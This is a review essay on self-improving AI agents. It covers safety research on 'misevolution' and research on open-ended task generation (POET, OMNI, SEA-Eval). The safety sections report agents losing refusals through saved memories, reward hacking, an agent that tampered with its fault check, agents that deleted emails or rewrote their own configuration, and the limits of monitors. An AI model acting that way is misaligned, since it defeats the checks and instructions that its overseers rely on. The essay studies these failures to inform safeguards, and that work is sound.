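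This control covers only what somebody measures. A reward for fixing bugs doesn't fall if the model also becomes more willing to write malware. In ordinary training, developers can inspect the data and add examples of the model refusing such requests. They have fewer chances to do this when a system writes its own tasks and memories.

### Getting better at one thing and worse at another

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call self-improvement that leads to unintended harmful behaviour "misevolution". They tested changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it calls models and combines their answers).

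In the memory test, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on real software issues for three rounds and wrote down strategies that helped. In the workflow test, a search program spent 20 iterations revising a workflow to raise its score on programming exercises. Neither process involved harmful tasks. The researchers then asked both systems for harmful code, such as malware.

| Response to requests for harmful code (%) | Before | After | After, with a safety instruction |
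|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Memory: refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory: produced harmful code | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow: refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow: produced harmful code | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

The final workflow looked harmless. It generated three answers and had a model combine them into one. But the combining step favoured detailed answers, so in one case it chose a program that actually contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed messages as if it had.

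Changes to the weights had a similar effect. All the Absolute Zero models that Shao and colleagues tested were less safe after self-play. The team repeated the training for 200 steps, testing every ten, and safety declined gradually. Most of the Absolute Zero models were base models without a chat assistant's safety training, so they had fewer safeguards to lose. But SEAgent, a computer-use agent, refused harmful instructions before it trained itself and carried them out afterwards.

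Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. A simulated customer-service agent behaved well until round 50, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it was using refunds to get good ratings, which is reward hacking without any change to the model's weights. Each check used only ten test questions, so the size of the change is less certain than its timing.

In a larger test of the same problem, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories in which a bad shortcut had earned good feedback. Across seven leading models, an average of 71.8% of responses put the shortcut ahead of the interests of the user or the business. Without the histories, no responses did. The test shows that models readily copy misleading successes, but it can't show how often such histories would arise in practice.

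The results for tools are harder to interpret. In 25 pairs of tasks, agents could write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where a security flaw would matter, such as unpacking an archive that might overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Eight models acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases. Self-improvement doesn't necessarily explain the flaw, because a model might write the same insecure code without saving it as a tool. But saving the tool lets one mistake recur in many later tasks.

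### Why harmless memories weaken refusals

Shao and colleagues' coding result came from one model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The agents saved lessons from harmless web or household tasks and retrieved the three most relevant ones at each step of a new task, while the models' weights stayed unchanged. With lessons from a fixed set of past tasks, every model carried out more harmful requests on all three safety benchmarks. Some increases were only a few points, but 21 increases in 21 comparisons are unlikely to be due to chance.

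GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful browser requests with no memories and 51% with memories it had gathered as it worked. A longer prompt can itself distract a model, so the researchers also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the requests, so the content of the memories mattered much more than their length.

Zhao and colleagues trace the problem to the lessons the agents saved. Lessons from harmless tasks describe how to get something done, but almost never when to stop. For example, instructions for lighting a stove help a household agent with its normal work, but also with a request to start a fire. Retrieving more lessons made the agents less safe, even though each lesson was harmless.

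The researchers then added experience from 50 harmful tasks. Memories of completing these tasks made GPT-4o even less safe. Memories of refusing them limited the decline, but the agent also failed more harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often.

In these experiments, a person still has to ask for something harmful. An agent can also cause harm while carrying out an ordinary request, for instance by sharing more than the recipient should see. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated personal assistant that had access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health records and finances. In each of 48 sequences, the agent first did harmless tasks, during which it could edit its operating instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then stopped all editing and compared the agent with an otherwise identical one that had never changed itself.

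The self-editing agents completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged agents. They also behaved unsafely in 43.9% of tests, while the unchanged agents never did. This second comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers had searched for tests that the unchanged agent passed. Across all the versions of the tests they tried, the self-editing agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24%). These figures also come from a search for failures, so they don't show how often an assistant would misbehave in normal use.

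Edits to tools led to the most failures. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only if the caller requested it. This presumably saved effort on the original task, but the tool then exposed the details by default in every later use.

### Is the loss of safety inevitable?

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger argument that no society of agents can keep evolving, remain completely isolated and stay safe all at once. The proof uses the data-processing inequality to show that, without outside correction, the agents' weights can't gain information about what people consider safe. But the inequality allows the weights to keep all the information they already have.

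Wang and colleagues argue that agents would lose some safeguards because rare behaviours may not appear in the samples used for training. If a behaviour has probability $p$ in each sample, the chance that it never appears in $N$ samples is $(1-p)^N$. For example, if a model refuses a particular kind of dangerous request in one out of every 10,000 samples, there is a 45% chance that no such refusal appears in a round of 8,000. Nothing in that round's training then directly maintains the refusal, but it fades only if training on other things also weakens it. Wang and colleagues assume this happens, so they have identified a plausible risk but haven't proved that safety must vanish.

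Their experiment fits the prediction. Over 20 rounds, agents based on Qwen3-8B became easier to manipulate into answering harmful requests and less accurate on a test of truthfulness. In a version that updated the weights, the average harmfulness of answers under attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, though the attack already worked well at the start. That "society" consisted of one agent writing questions and another answering them. The paper also describes agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, inventing a religion and endorsing one another's extreme posts. These anecdotes have no comparison group, so they can't show that isolation was the cause.

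### How much can one alarming example show?

Two of the best-known warnings about self-directed learning each rest on a single case. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports that one agent raised its score by interfering with the check for a fault instead of fixing the fault. Absolute Zero reports that one Llama model wrote in its reasoning about outsmarting humans and other machines.

The first case is more informative because the agent defeated a safeguard. It proves that this kind of reward hacking can happen, but not how often it does or whether other models would do the same. The Absolute Zero passage is much weaker evidence. The original model was trained on human writing, which includes many stories about machines that outwit people, and it might produce similar text if sampled often enough. To find out whether self-play made a difference, researchers would need to count such passages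 before and after it, and test whether they affect what the model does.

### What protections have people tested?

The simplest protection is to keep the scoring where the agent can't edit it, as Skill∞ and the Darwin Gödel Machine do. Zhang and colleagues also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents in a sandbox, isolated from other systems, and made each self-modification traceable. Neither system's developers measured how much cheating such barriers prevent. Protecting the score also doesn't safeguard behaviour that the score doesn't measure. Shao and colleagues' coding agent, for example, came to refuse half as often without tampering with any test.

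The evidence for independent review is somewhat better. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning before its answer goes out. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs from agents that had edited their instructions or memory, but only 55% from agents that had edited tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool. Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each new tool for flaws and having a second model check it again whenever the agent reuses it in a new setting, but they haven't tested this.

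Prompt warnings and extra safety training helped by very different amounts. Telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced the rate of harmful shortcuts from 71.8% to 51.4%. A reminder to check software for safety raised the rate at which Qwen3-235B refused to adopt software with hidden malicious code from 7% to 69%. Extra safety training after Absolute Zero's self-play raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-play.

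Periodic safety tests could catch drift that the reward misses. Wang and colleagues propose, but didn't try, comparing the agents with their original model every few rounds and restoring an earlier version if they have moved too far. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes tests for harmful changes through memory and tools, so at least some evaluators now look for the problem. But the customer-service agent went wrong between two tests, and restoring its old memory wouldn't recover the refunds. Even an agent that passes 100 independent tests could still fail about 3% of the time, and it may change again the next day.

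Limits on what an agent may edit work best when software enforces them. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) cites a report of an agent that began deleting a user's emails after it condensed its history and lost the instruction to ask first. It also cites a report of another that scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file, which people noticed two weeks later. An agent can lose or rewrite a rule in its notes, but an email program that required the user's approval for each deletion would have stopped the first agent even without the instruction. Enforced limits also make agents less flexible. Hyperagents, for example, got its most transferable improvements from changing code that the Darwin Gödel Machine had kept fixed.

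### Can people govern what they can't predict?

Sheth and colleagues argue that unpredictability is built into open-ended systems, because the definition requires endless novelty. Let $R_t(A)$ be the harm that an observer at time $t$ expects from an artifact $A$, and $\epsilon$ the most they will accept. A safety certificate fails if, for some later times $t' < t^*$,

$$R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \quad\text{but}\quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon.$$

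Approving the first hundred designs therefore doesn't ensure the next thousand are safe. Sheth and colleagues add that small early differences can grow, which makes it hard to reproduce a failure or trace its cause. They also think speed, novelty and safety trade off against one another, so a system can't maximize all three.

This is a good argument against one-time approval, but it doesn't show that such systems can't be governed. People can be sure of some of a system's limits even when they can't predict what it will produce. AlphaGo's moves surprised experts, but the rules of Go limited it to legal ones. The definition of open-endedness also requires learnability, so continued review should be of some use.

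Hughes and colleagues, who proposed that definition, emphasize this second point more. They picture people and AI systems building on each other's discoveries, and argue that every exchange is a chance to add a safety measure. For example, people could decide which discoveries the system builds on, or require an explanation before it goes further. Measurements and documents from outside the loop would also end the isolation that Wang and colleagues' argument depends on. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the danger grows when a system acts directly in the world, and Sheth and colleagues also recommend human review. The two groups therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

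The practical difference between them is whether review can keep up. A person can read one new skill a day, but not thousands, and may not understand the most advanced ones. Sheth and colleagues suggest having cheap automated monitors screen everything and pass doubtful cases to stronger models or people. Das and colleagues' monitor, an early version of this first stage, missed 23 of 79 harmful outputs from agents that had only just begun to edit themselves.

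## What would open-ended growth require?

So far, AI systems that direct their own learning have either stopped improving or been run too briefly to show whether they would continue, though the debate about governing open-ended systems assumes that somebody can build one. To keep improving, a system would need a supply of new problems, a way to pick the worthwhile ones, a way to check results even when there is no clear right answer, and a memory that can add new abilities without losing old ones.

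### Obstacle courses that grow with the walker

The best-known early attempt to generate problems endlessly, *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), predates LLM agents. Its algorithm invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker while neural networks learn to cross them. POET starts with an easy course and an untrained walker, then repeats four steps.

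1. It makes random changes to courses whose walkers are already doing well.
2. It discards new courses that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and keeps the most novel of the rest.
3. Each walker trains on its own course.
4. Every so often, POET tries walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The last step turned out to be essential. A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground, but the same gait can carry it over tall stumps. Nobody has to know in advance that training on one course will prepare a walker for another.

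The original POET judged novelty by features its designers had picked, such as stump height and gap width. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) compared courses by how they rank the walkers. Suppose three walkers come first, second and third on flat ground, recorded as $(0.5, 0, -0.5)$. A gentle slope that gives the same order is at distance 0, so it poses no new kind of challenge. A course with stumps that puts the third walker first and moves the others down a place gives $(0, -0.5, 0.5)$, at a distance of about 1.2. This measure would work in any world where agents get scores. *Enhanced POET* also used a small evolving network to generate the terrain, so courses could become more intricate over time.

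To test whether POET's indirect route mattered, the researchers took 15 courses it had solved and tried to solve them in other ways with the same amount of computation. Direct training and a hand-designed curriculum, which gradually raised the ground from flat to its full height, both worked on courses from early in the runs but did much worse on later ones. The comparison favours POET because it used only courses that POET had already solved, so it doesn't show that POET would solve a course chosen in advance.

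### Borrowing a sense of what is interesting

Richer worlds have too many possible problems for an agent to try them all. A household robot could spend forever arranging cutlery in slightly different patterns. Selecting tasks by learning progress, as MAGELLAN does, wouldn't stop it, because the robot would learn a little from each new pattern.

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) built *OMNI*, which uses a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting. They tested it in Crafter, a simplified 2D Minecraft, with 15 ordinary tasks, 90 dull repeats such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks on which every attempt failed. OMNI sets how often the agent practises each task based on learning progress, then multiplies that rate by 0.001 if GPT-3 labels the task boring. They ran a similar test with GPT-4 in BabyAI, a grid world of rooms and keys. The table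 shows the median number of tasks learned across ten runs.

| How the agent chose its practice | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, the 15 ordinary tasks | BabyAI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| Learning progress and interest | 82 | 14 | 8 |

OMNI even learned more tasks overall, including the dull ones it had mostly skipped. But the researchers had decided beforehand that the repeats were boring, so the Crafter result shows that GPT-3 could recognise repetition, which is easier than recognising a promising new idea.

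*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removes the fixed list of tasks. A language model reads examples of what earlier agents learned or failed to learn, proposes a new task, and writes Python code for the simulated world and the reward. A separate check compares the proposal with similar earlier tasks and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different. An agent then trains on the task, starting from the network that solved the most similar earlier task. If the agent fails, the language model can make the task easier.

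In one run of OMNI-EPIC, agents learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The system then combined the two into a new task, which an agent also learned. When an agent couldn't push a box across a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the box. Agents solved 16 tasks in this run and failed six, and one more was rejected as dull. A longer run generated task ideas over 200 iterations, but the researchers assumed that agents could solve them all, so it demonstrates variety rather than learning.

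Both systems rely on human judgement, which their models learned from text that people wrote. Nobody has to approve each task, which saves a great deal of work, but the standard is still human, and OMNI's Crafter prompt included examples of how to apply it. Judgement learned this way can also be conventional. The small Qwen3 agent, for example, kept setting itself stock programming exercises. Faldor and colleagues couldn't find OMNI-EPIC's environments online, and they suggest that a growing archive might lead the model well beyond human examples. This is possible, but they haven't tested it.

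### Watching the agent play

Most of these systems choose the next task from scores or written summaries, which can hide a near miss. In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) instead had a model choose the task after watching a video of the agents. They tested this on team battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. In one recording, a team gained a clear advantage in numbers and then lost to a single remaining enemy. The team's win rate was 0%, but the model recommended more practice on the same battle, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

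The better evidence comes from three battles that no curriculum included. After practising on tasks chosen in different ways, the agents trained briefly on each battle. The table shows how often they then won.

| How the agents practised beforehand | 10 marines against 11 (%) | 3 stalkers against 4 zealots (%) | 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No earlier practice | 40 | 4 | 16 |
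| Random tasks | 49 | 0 | 59 |
| Model with text only | 51 | 0 | 21 |
| Model with text and video | 53 | 84 | 76 |

Video made a large difference in two of the three battles. Without it, the model's choices were worse than random ones in the last battle, so a language model's suggestions about what to practise aren't necessarily useful. The model also chose from a fixed menu of maps that people had made, so it could order the tasks well but not add new ones.

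### Worlds made on demand

A model that generates whole worlds could give an agent much more to practise on. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent built on the company's Gemini model that plays 3D games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The agent can practise alone because one model sets tasks and another scores its attempts. Genie 3 can supply new places to practise by turning a text description or an image into a world the agent can move around in.

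The team reports that SIMA 2 taught itself new skills in environments it had never seen. However, most of its training data consists of recordings of people playing, and the team assessed its performance in Genie 3's worlds qualitatively. SIMA 2 is therefore a working example of the idea, but weak evidence that generated worlds can sustain growth. Google DeepMind has since released a successor to Genie 3 with sound, advanced physics and more natural human movement (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, October 2026).

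Greater realism would help with variety, but scoring would still be hard. OMNI-EPIC's code can read a ball's exact position from the simulator, but a generated world provides only pictures and sound, so another model has to judge what happened. An agent might also learn to exploit mistakes in the world's physics.

### Checking work without an answer key

OMNI-EPIC has the language model write a reward function and a success check for each task. If the task is to run forward, the reward function might favor speed and a natural running motion, which helps the agent learn, while the success check only tests whether the agent passed a certain point. Since the check doesn't affect training, the agent has less opportunity to exploit it. But as in DeepSeek's pipeline, the same model writes both functions, so both could reflect the same misunderstanding.

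The success check matched the verdicts of 50 people 72.7% of the time. That may be good enough for a single task, but new tasks build on old ones. If mistakes were independent, the check would judge all five tasks in a chain correctly only about 20% of the time.

These tasks at least have positions and distances to measure. For something like a presentation, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Eval*, suggest tracking how often the user has to correct the agent. Fewer corrections could mean that the agent has learned what the user wants, or that the user has stopped bothering to correct it. Jiang and colleagues accept that the measure can't capture matters of taste, such as how good a presentation looks.

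A model can directly judge what people find interesting, but Zhang and colleagues expected any such model to become unreliable once a system trains to earn high scores from it. They proposed correcting the model with new human ratings as often as necessary. J-Zero's results suggest that updating a judge can help, though J-Zero didn't use new human ratings.

### Remembering without losing old abilities

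POET and OMNI-EPIC mostly avoid forgetting by training a separate specialist for each task, but no single agent acquires all the abilities. The OMNI-EPIC paper gives no evidence that its specialists can do each other's tasks. An LLM agent usually keeps one growing collection of notes and skills, where a new entry can interfere with an old one.

SEA-Eval tests whether such a memory saves effort. An agent does the same job three times, then two variants that change details such as a file name or website. If it has learned a method, it should need fewer tokens each time, including on the variants. The table gives average token use, in thousands, on 12 easy jobs. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 except Codex, which used GPT-5.5.

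| Agent | First attempt | Third attempt | First variant | Second variant | Success (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GenericAgent | 199 | 64 | 96 | 140 | 95.0 |
| OpenClaw | 1,905 | 1,119 | 869 | 898 | 96.7 |
| Hermes | 356 | 227 | 234 | 299 | 65.0 |
| Claude Code | 252 | 100 | 172 | 105 | 91.7 |
| Codex | 129 | 115 | 107 | 158 | 85.0 |

GenericAgent and OpenClaw succeed almost equally often, so success rates alone don't show the difference in what they learn. Jiang and colleagues call OpenClaw's progress "pseudo-evolution" because the median change in its token use from the first attempt to the third was close to zero. But its average token use fell by 41%, so it must have used far fewer tokens on some jobs. The evidence for a difference is stronger when the agents do unrelated jobs in between. On a variant of the original job, GenericAgent then used a median of 29% fewer tokens than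 at first, while OpenClaw used 22% more.

An agent can do familiar jobs more efficiently without learning to do new ones. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) test abilities more directly with EvoPathBench, a set of simulated trading tasks. An agent gets five chances to update its notes or skills. After each one, the researchers freeze a copy of the agent and test it on tasks it can't learn from. Some task sequences repeat one kind of market, some introduce unrelated kinds, and some reverse a rule that the agent has learned.

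The table compares agents that update their skills in several different ways against an agent that keeps nothing. The middle columns show the gain in score over that agent, first in similar markets and then in markets that differ more. The last two columns show how often an old ability got worse after unrelated learning, and by how much when it did.

| Method | Gain, similar markets | Gain, different markets | Got worse (%) | Average drop |
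|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keeps nothing | 0 | 0 | 23.6 | 3.1 |
| SkillBoost | 1.60 | 0.54 | 21.3 | 3.4 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.82 | 0.29 | 13.4 | 3.3 |
| SkillOpt | 0.76 | −0.27 | 20.8 | 5.6 |
| SkillGrad | 0.56 | −0.38 | 24.1 | 2.5 |
| SkillX | 0.25 | −0.09 | 10.6 | 3.2 |

Every method gained less in different markets, and three did worse there than an agent with no memory. Many of the declines counted as forgetting are noise, because the agent with no memory has nothing to forget, yet its score fell in 23.6% of cases. SkillOpt is the clearest case of forgetting because its drops were much larger than that agent's. SkillBoost did best overall, but it comes from the same research team as the benchmark.

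No method reliably replaced a rule after the market reversed it. The agents saw only two examples of the new rule, but a growing agent would presumably have to correct old beliefs all the time.

Lin and colleagues traced much of the difficulty to choosing between updates. When an agent wrote four candidate skills instead of one, the best candidate improved, but the gap between it and the one the agent kept also grew. Stricter acceptance rules made the agent more cautious but no better at judging updates. They halved the share of harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but also made the agent miss an improvement 16.5% of the time.

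### How would anyone know?

A system that will keep growing and one that is about to stall can look the same for a long time. Wang and colleagues compared the original and enhanced versions of POET by counting the new environments in each run. An environment counted if it was neither too easy nor too hard for all the agents produced so far, and if the system eventually solved it. The two versions started out at a similar pace. The original levelled off after about 20,000 iterations because its environments could contain only a few kinds of obstacle. The enhanced version was still finding new environments at 60,000 iterations, after about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

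This count covers *continued novelty*, but only relative to the system's own agents, so trivial things could count as new if the population is weak. Faldor and colleagues also require that a language model rate each task as interesting, which again relies on judgement borrowed from humans.

A separate observer could test for *continued learnability*, the other half of the definition of open-endedness. Cowsik and colleagues came close to this when they tested fresh learners on earlier and later self-play programs. If later material stopped helping new learners, the system might be producing novelty that is no use for learning.

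*Transfer to held-out tasks* would show that the agent itself has improved. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that a working patch does not show this by itself, since the agent may have just tried more times or seen a similar case. They recommend comparing the updated agent with a frozen earlier version on new tasks under the same conditions, and reporting what got worse as well as what improved.

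The remaining sign is the *absence of a plateau as computation rises*. Enhanced POET slowed slightly after 30,000 iterations, which Wang and colleagues attribute to harder courses taking longer to learn. More computation should restore the pace if they are right, but not if the world has run out of possibilities. They expect it to run out eventually, because a walker can physically cross only so many courses. No finite run can prove that growth will continue forever, so these tests can only rule out stagnation over the period measured.

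A fixed benchmark can't measure open-ended growth, because it can't register any improvement after an agent reaches the highest possible score. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show whether the model could learn a thousand stranger games. A fixed benchmark also doesn't measure abilities its designers didn't think of, and a developer can train on tasks that resemble it. It is still useful for checking whether an agent transfers skills to new tasks or forgets old ones, as long as nobody treats the highest score as the limit of the agent's ability.

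### Three views of where growth should come from

Some people think developers can keep building environments. This approach has the best record, since leading models have improved on tasks that people wrote, selected or generated with pipelines they designed. Automation has also made environments cheaper to build, and buyers can pay for the abilities they want. Developers don't need an endless supply of problems if a very large set covers most valuable work. But somebody has to anticipate what the agent should practise, which becomes harder as the agent moves beyond what people can do.

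Wang and colleagues believe that agents will have to invent their own problems. They argue that the steps towards a distant achievement often look unrelated to it, so no one can plan the whole route. Microwave ovens, for instance, came from research on radar. Their strongest example is evolution, which had no list of tasks and is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence. But evolution took billions of years, and OMNI was developed because most self-made problems aren't worth solving. POET's success on late courses supports the argument in one small world. For LLM agents, no comparable result shows that self-chosen goals lead to achievements that human-chosen ones can't. Jiang and colleagues also want agents to start their own learning eventually, but note that current agents still need people to specify the first tasks.

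There is a case for keeping human direction whoever is right about that, because even if agents could choose all their own goals, the results might be novel and learnable but useless or harmful to people. Jiang and colleagues recommend enforcing limits outside the agent, through permissions and isolated environments. Zhang and colleagues propose regular human ratings, which would keep people involved in defining what the system treats as interesting. But people are slow, and they might reject an odd-looking step that later proves essential. Wang and colleagues would accept more uncertainty, and write of algorithms that take us to "amazing places" without naming the destination. That uncertainty is much easier to accept when the worst outcome is a simulated walker falling off a stump than when the agent can spend money or change software that people rely on.
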